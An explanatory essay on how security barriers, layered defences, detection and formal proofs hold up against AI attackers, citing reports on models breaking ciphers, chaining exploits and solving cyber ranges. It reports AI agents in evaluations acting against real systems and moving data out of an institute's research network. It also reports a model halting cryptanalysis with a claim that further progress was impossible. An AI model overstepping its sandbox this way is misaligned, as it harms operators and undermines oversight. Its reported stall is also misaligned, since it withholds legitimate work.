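If attackers get a thousand times faster, the company can restore the old margin by making the key ten bits longer, because $2^{10}$ is 1,024. A large quantum computer could in principle search the keys in about $2^{64}$ steps, but the company would only need to double the key's length in response.

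The calculation assumes that the key is random and that the attacker has no better method than guessing. A company can ensure that its keys are random by generating them properly. Whether a better method exists is a mathematical question, and the answer is known for one cipher.

### A cipher with nothing to find

The one-time pad encrypts a message with a random key that is as long as the message and used only once. Suppose Mara wants to send a salary of 52 thousand, and she and the recipient share the random key 71. She adds the key to the message digit by digit and drops any carry, so 5 + 7 gives 2 and 2 + 1 gives 3, and she sends 23. The recipient subtracts the key digit by digit, again ignoring carries, and gets 52.

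An attacker who intercepts 23 can try all 100 keys. The result is every number from 00 to 99, once each, with nothing to show which is right. If $M$ is the message and $C$ is the encrypted version, then for every $m$ and $c$

$$P(M = m \mid C = c) = P(M = m),$$

so the attacker knows exactly as much about the salary as before. Cryptographers call this information-theoretic security. It holds against an attacker with unlimited intelligence and computing power, since the missing information isn't in the encrypted message.

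Claude Shannon proved in the 1940s that a cipher can hide everything about a message's content, even from an attacker with unlimited computing power, only if it has at least as many possible keys as possible messages. A company sending a large file would therefore have to deliver an equally large key in advance by another safe route, and could never reuse it. The guarantee covers only secrecy, so an attacker can still alter the message. For example, if adding the key to a salary of 52 thousand encrypts it as 23, someone who changes the 23 to 33 in transit raises the salary to 62 thousand without knowing what it was.

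### Security that rests on an unproved belief

The AES cipher uses one short key for a file of any length. Almost every wrong key decrypts the file to nonsense, so an attacker with unlimited computing power could try every key and recognise the right one. The file is safe only if no shortcut is much faster than trying every key, and nobody has proved this for AES. A proof that any cipher with short keys resists every efficient attack would also settle the P versus NP problem, which is still unsolved.

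Cryptographers can prove something weaker for methods such as those that let two strangers agree on a key. Pavlovic describes cryptographers' idea of security as a guarantee that any successful attack would also solve a known hard problem, such as factoring a large number into primes. That problem may still have an easy solution that nobody has found.

The evidence for these beliefs is mostly that people have tried to find shortcuts and failed, which is the kind of evidence Anderson distrusted in 1972. It is stronger here than for an operating system. A full description of AES fits in a few pages, the cipher has not changed since 2001, and thousands of specialists have attacked the same few operations. But their failure to find a shortcut does not establish that AI models will fail too.

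### What AI systems have done to ciphers

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) reported two attacks that its researchers found with Mythos Preview. The more serious one was on HAWK, a digital signature scheme that was a candidate for a US standard meant to resist quantum computers. HAWK's public key is a disguised description of a simple lattice (a regular grid of points in many dimensions), and the secret key removes the disguise. Mythos Preview found a symmetry in the lattice that nobody had noticed and used it to recover secret keys faster.

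GeekWeek's *Sztuczna inteligencja złamała szyfr w 60 godzin* gives the estimated number of operations needed to break each version:

| Version | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| HAWK-256, a small version for testing attacks | $2^{64}$ | $2^{38}$ |
| HAWK-512 | $2^{150}$ | $2^{108}$ |
| HAWK-1024 | $2^{288}$ | $2^{182}$ |

SC Media's *AI model discovers cryptographic weaknesses in HAWK and AES* reports that the attack recovered a key from the test version of HAWK in 3 hours and 42 minutes on a 96-core server. Breaking HAWK-512 would still take about ten million years at a billion billion operations a second, but this one attack removed 42 bits of its security margin. Human experts had reviewed HAWK for over two years, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says its Mythos model found vulnerabilities in cryptographic algorithms*, while the model needed 60 hours and about $100,000 to find the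 attack. Larger keys would have made HAWK too big or slow to compete, and ITWeb's *The lock that will always be broken* reports that HAWK's developers withdrew it the next day.

The other attack was on a seven-round version of AES-128. The full cipher encrypts data in ten rounds, and researchers study versions with fewer rounds to gauge its safety margin. Mythos Preview made the best attacks on seven rounds 200 to 800 times faster by removing one of the guesses an attacker has to make. It at first refused to continue, on the grounds that further progress was impossible, until a researcher prompted it to look for new ideas. Callas (2026), in *Anthropic A.I. Model Finds Flaws in Tough-to-Crack Encryption Algorithms*, points out that the attack still needs $2^{105}$ pieces of data, which nobody could ever collect. *An improved attack on 7-round AES* (2026) calls it an incremental improvement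 that leaves the full cipher unaffected.

A third result, on 30 November 2026, concerned ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two standards that governments and companies are adopting to prepare for quantum computers. Unreleased Claude models had found a quantum algorithm for some of the lattice problems behind them, but it is faster than earlier methods only for keys far larger than anyone uses. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic's AI finds a theoretical way to attack quantum-resistant encryption* (2026) reports that an independent group of 21 researchers estimated the attack would need at least a 302-digit number of quantum operations at the key sizes in use. The group expects others to improve the attack. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Found A Theoretical Weakness In Quantum-Resistant Encryption* explains the group's main concern, that larger keys may add much less protection against quantum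 computers than people had thought. If so, the usual remedy of lengthening the key would no longer work well.

None of these results threatens a cipher in everyday use, but they show that a cryptographic barrier can weaken in a way the key-size calculation doesn't capture. Faster computers weaken it at a known rate, while a better mathematician may find a shortcut that removes much of its strength in a day. Schneier (2026), in *Measuring LLMs' Ability to Perform Cryptanalysis*, quotes the developers of a new benchmark, who think AI attacks may soon match, and in some cases exceed, the best published attacks.

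Lattice schemes seem most exposed where designers added regular structure for efficiency. According to The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026), Anthropic has less long-term confidence in structured lattices after the November papers and more in unstructured ones, which are slower. Biometric Update's *Anthropic's findings leave digital identity's post-quantum transition on track* notes that SLH-DSA, a signature standard built on different mathematics, isn't affected. The review group recommends combining schemes with different foundations. If a program calculates its key from two secrets, each agreed by a different method, an attacker has to break both methods to learn the key.

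### Sound ciphers in faulty code

AI systems have been far more successful against encryption software. Carlini and colleagues report that Mythos Preview found weaknesses in several of the most popular cryptographic libraries, some of which let an attacker forge certificates or decrypt messages. All of these weaknesses came from oversights in the code, not from flaws in the algorithms.

These oversights can be ordinary. As of 2 November 2026, Anthropic's disclosure dashboard listed 13 public vulnerability records for wolfSSL, a library common in small devices (Anthropic, 2026). One function decrypted messages without checking the tag that reveals whether someone has altered them. Another accepted a signature made of two zeros as valid for any message. A third stored a message's length in 32 bits, so the count wrapped round after 4 gigabytes and allowed forgeries.

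An attacker who exploits one of these flaws does not have to spend the $10^{13}$ years, because that calculation applies to the cipher and not to the thousands of lines of code that surround it in a product. Developers can verify that code, as the HACL\* developers did, or write it in a way that makes some of these mistakes impossible.

### Languages that rule out memory errors

Each flaw that is found needs its own repair. By the same date, Anthropic had reported 5,087 vulnerabilities to open-source projects and knew of patches for 629. Galois, which sells formal verification, argues in *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This* that defenders will not keep up by patching and should instead use proofs to exclude whole classes of flaw. Developers can also exclude one large class without proofs if they choose a different programming language.

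In C and C++, a program can try to read or write at any address, and the programmer must make sure the address is valid. Rust, a newer language for the same kind of work, does most of this checking automatically. Each array carries its length, and a program that tries to access an element beyond the end stops with an error. The compiler also tracks which part of the program is responsible for each piece of memory, and rejects code that might use memory after releasing it. If Mara's file server had been written in Rust, the faulty bounds check that wrapped past $2^{64}$ would have caused an error instead of a leak.

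Google now writes much of its new Android code in Rust. The Hacker News (2025) reports that Android had 223 memory-safety vulnerabilities in 2019 and fewer than 50 in 2024. *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reports that in 2025 they made up less than 20% of all Android vulnerabilities for the first time, compared with about 70% typically across the industry. Vander Stoep estimates that Android's C and C++ code has historically had about 1,000 memory-safety vulnerabilities per million lines. The 5 million lines of Rust had produced one, or 0.2 per million.

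That comparison rests on a single flaw, which Google caught before release, so the exact ratio means little. With worse luck there might have been six flaws, but Rust would still be more than 800 times better. A fairer objection is that people have had many more years to search the older code. Google's engineers also chose Rust and have an interest in its success, though only a very large bias could explain a difference this large.

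Rust does not prevent the remaining 80% or so of vulnerabilities. If a programmer rewrote Mara's server in Rust but kept checking each file name before expanding its abbreviations, the server would still send the wrong file.

### The unsafe block in a virtual machine monitor

Rust also allows an exception for tasks, such as controlling hardware, that require direct access to memory addresses. The programmer has to put that code in a block marked "unsafe", where the compiler permits a few operations whose safety it can't check. About 4% of Android's Rust code, or some 200,000 lines, is in such blocks. If this code were as faulty as old C code, it would contain around 200 memory-safety vulnerabilities. Vander Stoep suggests that it has far fewer because most of Rust's checks still apply there and reviewers know exactly which lines need extra attention.

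Mythos Preview found a case in which that attention wasn't enough, in a virtual machine monitor. This is the program that lets one physical computer run several simulated ones, called guests, and keeps them apart. Cloud companies rely on it to put customers who don't trust each other on the same hardware. Carlini and colleagues report that the monitor was in production use and written in a memory-safe language, but one of its unsafe operations let a malicious guest write into the monitor's own memory. An attacker could easily crash the monitor this way, but Mythos Preview failed to produce a working exploit that did more.

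Carlini and colleagues didn't name the monitor because its developers had not yet fixed it. On the same day, AWS's *CVE-2026-5747* (2026) announced a fix for a flaw that fits the description and thanked Anthropic for reporting it. The flaw was in Firecracker, Amazon's open-source monitor written in Rust. A guest and the monitor exchange data through a shared queue, and the guest sets the queue's size before the device starts. Firecracker also let the guest change the size afterwards, when the monitor was already relying on the original size. An attacker needed full control of the guest to try this, and needed further conditions, such as a modified guest operating system, to have a chance of running code on the host. AWS said none of its own services were affected.

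Rapid7's *CVE-2023-50711* describes a similar flaw in another Rust library for virtual machine monitors. The library stored an array's length in a header and didn't compare it with the array's real length when loading the array from outside. Ordinary safe code that relied on the header could then read past the array's end. The fix added the comparison and allowed only unsafe code to change the header. Safe Rust therefore prevents such errors only if every unsafe block maintains the conditions that the rest of the program relies on.

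A memory-safe language doesn't remove every memory error, but it confines them to places where people can look for them. This helps the defender more than making each error harder to exploit, because a more capable attacker still gains little from searching the 96% of the code where the compiler has already ruled out these errors.

### Pointers that the processor checks

Billions of lines of C and C++ will remain in use for a long time. CHERI is a processor design that protects such programs without a rewrite, although developers have to recompile them and sometimes change them slightly. Researchers at the University of Cambridge and SRI International began developing it in 2010.

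On an ordinary processor, a pointer is a memory address stored as a number, and a program can turn any number into a pointer. CHERI makes each pointer a capability in Hardy's sense, which contains the address, the limits of the memory it can reach and the operations it allows. A hidden one-bit tag marks the pointer as genuine. Whenever the program uses the pointer, the processor checks that the tag is set, that the address lies within the limits and that the operation is allowed. No instruction can widen the limits, and writing ordinary data over any part of a pointer clears its tag. An attacker who controls the program's input therefore can't forge a pointer.

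On a CHERI processor, FreeBSD's overlong login message would have caused a fault at the first byte past the end of the buffer. The attacker could have crashed the server but not taken it over.

Microsoft's security researchers estimated in 2020 that CHERI's basic design would have stopped nearly a third of the memory-safety vulnerabilities reported to the company in 2019. With additional protections, mainly against the use of memory after its release, it would have stopped at least two thirds. Those protections are necessary because a genuine pointer still works after the program gives its memory to something else, unless the system finds and cancels the pointer.

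CHERI does not prevent crashes, logic errors or some smaller overflows. For example, if one pointer covers a whole record that stores a user's name next to an administrator flag, a name that is too long can still overwrite the flag. CHERI's protection also depends on the processor behaving correctly, so its basic checks don't rule out attacks like Spectre and Rowhammer. Its main drawbacks are that it requires new hardware and doubles the size of pointers.

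### Checking the whole input first

Many of the flaws in earlier sections began when a program acted on input it had only partly checked. Language-theoretic security, which researchers such as Len Sassaman, Meredith Patterson and Sergey Bratus developed from about 2010, treats the set of acceptable inputs as a language with a grammar. The program should check the entire input against the grammar before acting on any of it, and reject the input if it doesn't fit. A grammar that limited every recorded size to the size of the file would have rejected the file that crashed lean-zip's archive reader.

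The grammar has to be simple because no algorithm can decide in every case whether two context-free grammars, which can describe brackets nested to any depth, accept exactly the same inputs. An algorithm can always decide this for two machines with a fixed, finite number of states, which recognise a simpler class of languages. This matters when two programs have to agree on what a message means. If a certificate authority and a browser read the same certificate differently, an attacker may get the authority to approve one name and the browser to accept another.

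EverParse, a tool from Microsoft Research, generates a parser in C, with a machine-checked proof, from a developer's description of a message format. The description can include conditions such as "this field gives the length of the next one". The proof shows that the parser never reads outside the input and accepts exactly the messages that match the description. For messages in shared memory, it also shows that the parser reads each byte at most once, so an attacker can't change a value between the check and the use. Microsoft uses such parsers in the networking part of Hyper-V, its virtual machine monitor.

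Even a more capable attacker will find nothing to exploit in a parser like this if the description is right and the tools work. But the parser establishes only that a message is well formed, and a well-formed request may still be for the wrong file. The method also offers little protection against inputs that are themselves programs, such as the JavaScript in a web page, because Rice's theorem rules out a general test for what a program will do.

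### Removing the connection

A company can also remove the path an attack would take. If the computer that holds the salary file has no network connection, no attacker can reach it over the internet, however capable they are.

Some organisations need data to travel in one direction only. A power station may want to send temperature readings to head office without letting anyone there, including an intruder, send commands back. A firewall could block the commands, but it is software that follows rules and can have flaws. A data diode blocks them using an optical fibre with a light source at the station's end and only a light detector at the other. The detector cannot send light back down the fibre, whatever input it receives.

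The drawback is that the sender gets no confirmation that a message arrived. It has to send everything with enough repetition to survive errors, and many ordinary protocols don't work at all because they wait for acknowledgements. Engineers also can't repair the station remotely, and somebody has to carry in the updates.

Leaving out a single function is a milder version of the same idea. The flaw in Firecracker affected only an optional method of connecting devices, so users who had never switched it on were safe without a patch. AWS advised anyone who couldn't upgrade to switch it off, and warned that this might slow data transfer. Mara's company could fix its original flaw by refusing abbreviations, though everyone would then have to type full file names.

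Attackers then use the routes that remain. Stuxnet, a program that damaged centrifuges at an Iranian uranium plant and became public in 2010, reached computers with no internet connection, most likely on a USB stick. In 2020, attackers hid malicious code in genuine updates from the software company SolarWinds, and customers installed it. In 2021, criminals used a stolen password to enter the network of Colonial Pipeline, which supplies fuel to the eastern United States. The password was for a remote-access account that nobody used any more, and the break-in would have failed if the company had deleted the account.

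The security of a system with no network connection still depends on the people who enter the building, the suppliers of its parts and the files people carry in. A more capable attacker can't reach the system over a network either, but may be much better at persuading an employee to plug in a USB stick.

### What these barriers have in common

Each of these defences has a rule that fits in a sentence, such as "every access must stay within the pointer's limits" or "light travels only one way". Because the rule defines what is allowed instead of listing attacks, it also excludes attacks nobody has thought of. Only a small trusted part has to enforce the rule, and specialists can examine that part far more thoroughly than the whole system. The rule's assumptions are also explicit, so the owner of an isolated computer knows to look for a second cable, whereas flaws in a large unverified program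 can take forms its owner doesn't expect.

These advantages apply only where such a short rule can express the owner's aim. The company wants people to see salaries only when they have a good reason. It can require a key to open the file, but the key's length does not affect whether its holder has a good reason.

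## What layers add, and when they fail together

When a company can't express what it wants in a short rule, it can still rely on defence in depth. How much the layers add depends mostly on whether they tend to fail at the same time.

### Three layers that each miss one attack in ten

Suppose an attacker emails Mara a program that tries to copy the salary file. The mail filter misses one such program in ten, the sandbox on her laptop fails to contain one in ten, and the file server, which blocks unusual requests, misses one in ten. If the failures are independent, so that one layer's failure makes the others no more likely to fail, the chance of getting past all three is

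$$0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.001.$$

Now suppose that in 2% of attacks something defeats all three layers at once. The attacker might have the password of an administrator who can switch them all off. The chance of success becomes

$$0.02 + 0.98 \times 0.001 \approx 0.021,$$

or about 2.1%, which is 21 times higher. A fourth layer of the same quality would bring it down only to 2.0%, because the stolen password defeats that layer too. If the company instead made the password half as likely to be stolen, the figure would fall to 1.1%.

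Attackers can also try more than once. If each try succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the rest, the chance of at least one success in $n$ tries is $1-(1-p)^n$.

| Tries | Three independent layers | Hard barrier |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 0 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 0 |
| 10,000 | 99.995% | 0 |

The middle column assumes that each attempt has an independent chance of success. But a filter gives the same result every time it checks the same program, so the attacker has to keep changing the program. That used to take a person a lot of tedious work, but an AI agent can now do it easily.

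An attacker's chance of getting past a barrier is zero only while the barrier's assumptions hold. But if there is a 1% chance that the company generated its encryption key badly, the attacker's overall chance can't rise above 1%, however many tries they make. With friction, more tries can keep raising the attacker's chance.

The table also assumes that an attacker has to start over after each failure, which takes 1,000 tries on average. Real attackers can often keep their progress. Someone who gets past the mail filter and can stay on Mara's laptop while working on the sandbox needs an average of ten tries per layer, or 30 altogether.

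### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

Engineers have measured how often separately built software fails together. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program from the same specification without consulting each other. All the versions run on the same input, and the system uses the majority's answer. The Airbus A310 used two separately written programs to control the slats and flaps on its wings. A Swedish railway system did the same for its signals and turned them red if the programs disagreed.

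Predictions of how reliable such systems would be usually assumed that the versions fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Each version had to pass 200 tests. The researchers then ran them all on a million randomly generated cases and compared the results with those of a carefully checked reference program.

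Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right more than 99% of the time. If their failures had been independent, their individual failure rates would imply about 127 cases in which two or more programs failed, but there were 1,255. The expected number of cases in which three or more failed was less than one, but there were 704, including two in which eight programs failed.

Programs from the two universities also failed together, so the students' shared classrooms don't explain this. One Irvine program failed on fewer than one case in a thousand overall, but it failed on all 323 cases where one of the Virginia programs failed, so it would have been useless as a backup for that program.

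About half the faults that Knight and Leveson found affected two or more programs. In one task, the programs had to decide whether three points lie on a straight line. A program can do this by measuring the angle at one of the points, which is 0 or 180 degrees if the points are in line. More than one student forgot one of these two cases. The specification was clear, but some parts of a problem are harder than others, and people working independently make the same mistakes on the harder parts.

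The test cases were random, but an attacker would look for inputs on which several versions fail, or combine different flaws from each version. The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture did the latter with Lean and Nanoda.

### The argument over the experiment

The strongest objections came from Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of N-version programming at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), and several of his former students. They argued that the student programmers had worked too casually, that 200 acceptance tests were too few, and that a disciplined process would have removed most of the faults. In a UCLA experiment with six programs, they had found only one pair of identical faults among the 82 removed before acceptance.

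Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, answered that counting identical faults doesn't test whether programs fail independently. Two programs can fail on the same input because of different mistakes, sometimes in unrelated parts of the code. The UCLA group had not published the failure rates needed to check for this. A later NASA experiment collected them, using 20 programs and a method similar to UCLA's. Its team, which included one of the critics, also rejected the idea that the programs failed independently. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, the abstract of that NASA work, explains that engineers had hoped redundancy would help software as it helps hardware. Duplicating hardware works well because spare parts wear out separately, but design mistakes don't come from wear.

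Diversity still improves reliability. In the 1986 experiment, a single program failed on average 700 times in a million cases, while a group of three, chosen from the 27 and deciding by majority vote, failed about 40 times. In the NASA experiment, the figures were 6,000 and 200. Voting therefore made the programs roughly 17 and 30 times more reliable. But if the failures in the 1986 experiment had been independent, a group of three would have failed only about once in a million cases, so multiplying the individual failure rates would have greatly overstated the benefit of voting.

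Both experiments used small programs, and the 1986 versions had at most 1,004 lines. Knight and Leveson said their result might not extend to other applications. Testers can't always measure how often programs fail together in a new system. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't justify assuming independent failures in software that must almost never fail. To confirm that two programs fail together less than once in a billion hours, testers would have to run them for roughly a billion hours.

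The main obstacle to N-version programming used to be the cost of writing everything several times. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people have begun experimenting with it again because language models write programs cheaply. If one model writes all the versions, though, they may share even more mistakes than the students' programs did.

Knight and Leveson suggest copying hardware engineers, who look for causes that could disable several parts at once and change the design to remove them, instead of leaving diversity to chance. For Mara's company, that would mean checking whether one password, one supplier's library or one wrong setting could defeat several of its layers. Layers that do different jobs probably help more than several versions of the same check. A second permission check may well contain the same mistake as the first, while encryption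 protects the file in a different way.

### Linux held against remote attack and failed against local attack

In April 2026, Carlini and colleagues reported results on Linux that show layers both working and failing. The model Mythos Preview found a number of flaws that let an attacker write outside the intended memory area, many of which could be triggered over a network. But after several thousand scans, it had not turned any of them into a working remote exploit, which Carlini and colleagues attribute to Linux's defence in depth.

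The model did much better when it started as an ordinary user who could already run programs on the machine. In nearly a dozen cases it gained complete control by combining two, three or sometimes four flaws. A single flaw often allowed only one forbidden action, such as reading the operating system's memory or writing to it. With the defences on, neither was much use alone, but a flaw that revealed where things were in memory was enough when combined with one that could change them.

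With the layers in place, these local attacks needed two to four flaws instead of one. That makes an attack more work, but the work of finding each flaw adds up instead of multiplying, as with the attacker who needs 30 tries instead of 1,000. The remote attacker probably has fewer suitable flaws to combine, because a local program can interact with far more of the operating system and see the results.

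The failure to attack Linux remotely is encouraging, but it does not prove that such an attack is impossible. The successful attacks are stronger evidence, though outsiders could not yet check them all because most of the flaws involved were still unpatched or had only just been fixed when the report came out.

Browsers also have several layers of defence, and people were getting through them before AI systems could. Böhme notes that one person, Manfred Paul, broke into Chrome, Firefox, Safari and Edge at a hacking contest in 2024. According to Carlini and colleagues, Mythos Preview combined four vulnerabilities to escape a browser's sandbox and then the operating system's.

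### FreeBSD's missing layers

At first, a standard defence called a stack canary looked as though it would contain the 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD's file server, which let a long login message overflow its space in memory. The canary is a secret value placed between a program's data and the record of which instructions to run next. An overflow has to overwrite the canary before it reaches that record, and the program stops when it finds the value changed.

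FreeBSD's developers had switched canaries on, but in a mode that protected only functions containing arrays of characters. The array that overflowed held integers, so the compiler added no canary there. FreeBSD also loaded its kernel at the same address every time, so an attacker didn't need a second flaw to locate its code.

The last obstacle was that the server rejected any message without an identifier that depended partly on facts about the machine. Guessing the identifier might have taken up to $2^{32}$ (about four billion) tries, but another part of the same server disclosed nearly all of those facts to anyone who asked. Mythos Preview found this disclosure and used it to reduce the search to a few guesses.

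Carlini and colleagues say they might have judged the flaw unexploitable from reading the code, because of the canaries. They learned otherwise only because the model built an exploit. A list of a product's defences is therefore a poor guide to how many of them cover a particular path through the code, and an attacker who can examine every path will look for the one with the fewest.

### Whether a secret address is a hard barrier

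Carlini and colleagues' label for address randomisation, a hard barrier, fits some attackers much better than others.

Suppose an operating system loads into one of 512 places in memory, chosen at random each time it starts. An attacker who can write to memory but not read it has one chance in 512 of guessing the place correctly, and a wrong guess will usually crash the machine. This makes it hard to take control of one particular computer unnoticed, but it is much less of an obstacle to someone who attacks a thousand computers and can expect to guess right on about two of them. Guessing a 128-bit key, however, would not be worthwhile with any realistic number of targets.

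An attacker who can also read the right part of memory doesn't have to guess the address. When attacking from a program already running on the machine, Mythos Preview needed one extra vulnerability in each chain to get past address randomisation, so the defence made attacks harder without preventing them. Against an attacker who can only send messages over a network, address randomisation is closer to a hard barrier, because the attacker has fewer ways to learn the address. This may be one reason the remote attacks on Linux failed.

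The other defence that Carlini and colleagues call hard is W^X, a rule that no area of memory may be both writable and executable. It stops an attacker from writing new instructions into memory and then running them there, but an attacker who wants the salary file may not need to do that. The FreeBSD exploit succeeded without breaking the rule, by rearranging fragments of code that the operating system already contained. Dullien's attack on the password server didn't even need to rearrange code.

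### Thirty-two steps through a network

Breaking into a company usually takes many steps on several computers. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests advanced models on such attacks in simulated networks called cyber ranges. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes one called The Last Ones, which has 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to finish it.

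Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts. In May 2026, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version had finished in 6 of 10. If every step were equally difficult and independent of the others, the chance $p$ of completing each one would satisfy $p^{32} = 0.3$ for the earlier version and $p^{32} = 0.6$ for the later one:

$$0.3^{1/32} \approx 0.96, \qquad 0.6^{1/32} \approx 0.98.$$

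An attacker who completed each step 90% of the time would get through all 32 steps only 3% of the time. Long attacks are therefore very hard for unreliable attackers, but this protection disappears quickly as attackers become more reliable. Raising the success rate per step from 96% to 98% roughly doubles the number of complete break-ins.

The steps were probably not equally difficult. The earlier version completed 22 steps on average, so its seven unsuccessful attempts averaged about 18. If the steps had been equally difficult, unsuccessful attempts would have ended after about 12. The model seems to have got through many of the early steps easily before a few later ones stopped it. A defender who counts 32 layers in such a network is including some that hardly slow the attacker.

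Ten attempts are also too few to establish that the newer version was better at this range, since the difference between 3 and 6 successes could be luck. The earlier version had never finished AISI's other range, while the newer version finished it in 3 of 10 attempts, which is a further sign of progress.

These networks were easy targets in important ways. The models started with network access, the networks had no active defenders or defensive tools, and nothing happened if a model did something that would normally set off an alarm. A model could therefore retry a failed step until its computing budget ran out.

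### A harder range, with nobody on watch

On 1 December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported results from Zero Energy, a much better protected network in which AISI had not planted any route for attackers. The security company SpecterOps helped to build the network, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped to review its design, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). Ordinary computers, management systems and research were kept in three separately administered groups. Administrators had a dedicated workstation, internal traffic was signed or encrypted, and automated software watched individual machines for attacks. The models' goal was to obtain the credential that controls the research group's Windows computers.

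In *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, Mathur reports that GPT-6.2 Astra solved the simulation in 12 out of 12 completed runs and GPT-6 Astra in 11 out of 11, with one further run cut short by an unrelated fault. GPT-5.6 Sol, an older model, failed every time. Twelve successes in a row are hard to explain by luck, since a model with a true success rate below about 78% would manage that less than one time in twenty.

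A typical run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports just over five hours for GPT-6.2 Astra, so some runs may have been much faster. It also reports that the range took five months to design, build and secure.

A mistake in the router's settings made the test easier than AISI intended. The models could make their connections appear to come from inside the network, and so reach protected services without first breaking into the outward-facing machines. That one mistake removed a layer of defence from a network that specialists had spent months securing. The calculation for Mara's three layers allowed 2% for this kind of common cause.

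Other conditions favoured the attackers. AISI had disabled the models' own safeguards and switched off a group of Windows protections, including one for stored credentials, because they worked poorly in the simulation. The computers also lacked recent patches. However, AISI regards the results as a minimum, because better tools, larger budgets or a human partner could improve them. The NCSC thinks many real company networks may be less secure than this one.

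The most important omission was a security team. Zero Energy had automated protection on its computers but nobody, human or AI, to respond to an incident. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* quotes Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy technology chief, who warned against reading the results as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. He added that they give no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team.

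### What a security team can do that a rule can't

A permission check applies to one request at a time. If an intruder uses Mara's account to open a thousand files at three in the morning, the server may correctly approve every request. Detection means watching for patterns like this, and response means acting on them, for example by cancelling the account's access, disconnecting a computer from the network or restoring damaged files from a backup.

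This changes the arithmetic because failed tries are no longer free. In the earlier example, an attacker who could keep their progress needed an average of 30 tries to get through three layers. Suppose that each failed try now has a 10% chance of raising an alarm, after which the team throws the attacker out. The chance of getting through one layer before that happens is

$$\frac{0.1}{0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.1} \approx 0.53,$$

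and the chance of getting through all three is about 15%. If half of all failed tries raise an alarm, it falls to 0.6%. If only 1% do, it is 77%.

Removing an attacker isn't enough if they can come back the same way. An attacker with a 15% chance of success per attempt has about an 80% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts. The team therefore has to find and close the route the attacker used, because otherwise each alarm only delays the break-in.

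Detection also depends on the attack taking long enough for somebody to notice. Suppose a team takes an average of $D$ hours to detect and stop an intruder and is equally likely to do so at any moment. An attack that needs $T$ hours then finishes before the team stops it with probability $e^{-T/D}$.

| Length of attack | Team that takes 24 hours on average | Team that takes 1 hour on average |
|---|---|---|
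| 3 days | 5% | almost none |
| 15.4 hours | 53% | almost none |
| 3 hours | 88% | 5% |

The team that takes a day gives good protection against a three-day attack but very little against a three-hour one. It would have to become 24 times faster to keep the original protection. The table doesn't account for hiding, and an agent that avoids alarms may have to work more slowly. GPT-6.2 Astra had no reason to be careful during its 15.4 hours in Zero Energy.

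Fastly's *Defending Against ARTEX and Agentic Offensive Frameworks* relays an FBI alert of 13 November 2026 about ARTEX, an open-source AI tool for security testing that criminals have adopted. The FBI described intrusions that reached privileged access in under three hours. Such tools try several routes at once and try again when blocked. Fastly sells defences against them, so it has reason to stress the danger, but it also passes on a useful warning from a gathering of security chiefs that logging and other defensive tools can fail under the volume of activity. If that happens, the attack that gets through the other layers also disables the tools meant to detect it, so the layers do not fail independently.

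An alarm may also fail to go off even when it is monitoring the attacker's activity. When AISI let AI agents attack a copy of its own working systems, one basic commercial alerting product didn't flag any of their activity. This result covers only that product, and AISI was also using a more advanced monitoring system.

After the Zero Energy results, Haigh advised fixing vulnerabilities within hours instead of days, watching continuously for signs of intrusion, and being able to isolate compromised systems while essential services keep running. He acknowledged that none of this was new, only more urgent. A company that has to respond within minutes will probably need software that cuts off suspicious accounts without waiting for a person. That software is itself a rule-based defence, and it can miss an attacker or cut off a legitimate user. If it reacts too readily, an attacker can lock Mara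 out of her files by making her account look suspicious.

During 2026, AI agents under test at several organisations acted against real systems in ways their operators had not intended. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) acknowledges that this happened in AISI's own tests. Mobile Europe's *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents attempt cyber attacks in UK test* reports that AISI's security team discovered the problem on 28 July after noticing unusual data transfers out of the institute's research systems. AISI paused its riskiest tests. Before resuming them, it restricted the agents' internet access and began monitoring the tests as they ran.

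How useful a late alarm is depends on what the attacker wanted. If an intruder deletes the salary file, the company can restore it from a backup the next morning, provided the intruder couldn't reach the backup. If the intruder copies the file, the team has to stop the transfer while it is happening, because restoring a backup can't make the salaries secret again.

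## Whether proofs could hold against attackers more capable than people

An alarm can't make the salaries secret again once an attacker has copied them, so Mara's company wants to know beforehand that no attacker can get the file. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) argue in *Provably Safe Systems* that only mathematical proof can provide this assurance when the attacker may be an AI system more capable than any person. Their critics object far more to their claims about the physical world than to those about software.

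### The argument

Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, and Omohundro reason roughly as follows:

1. However intelligent a system is, it can't do what is provably impossible.
2. If a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it, and a sufficiently powerful AI system may find that way.
3. Proofs are cheap to check, and AI will soon make them cheap to find.
4. Critical systems should therefore run only software that comes with a proof of safety.

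Even an attacker more intelligent than people can't do the impossible. Nobody will ever find an input that makes the corrected bounds check send bytes from outside the file, because none exists. An attacker can still look for a false assumption, or do some harm that the theorem doesn't cover, as happened with the Wi-Fi handshake.

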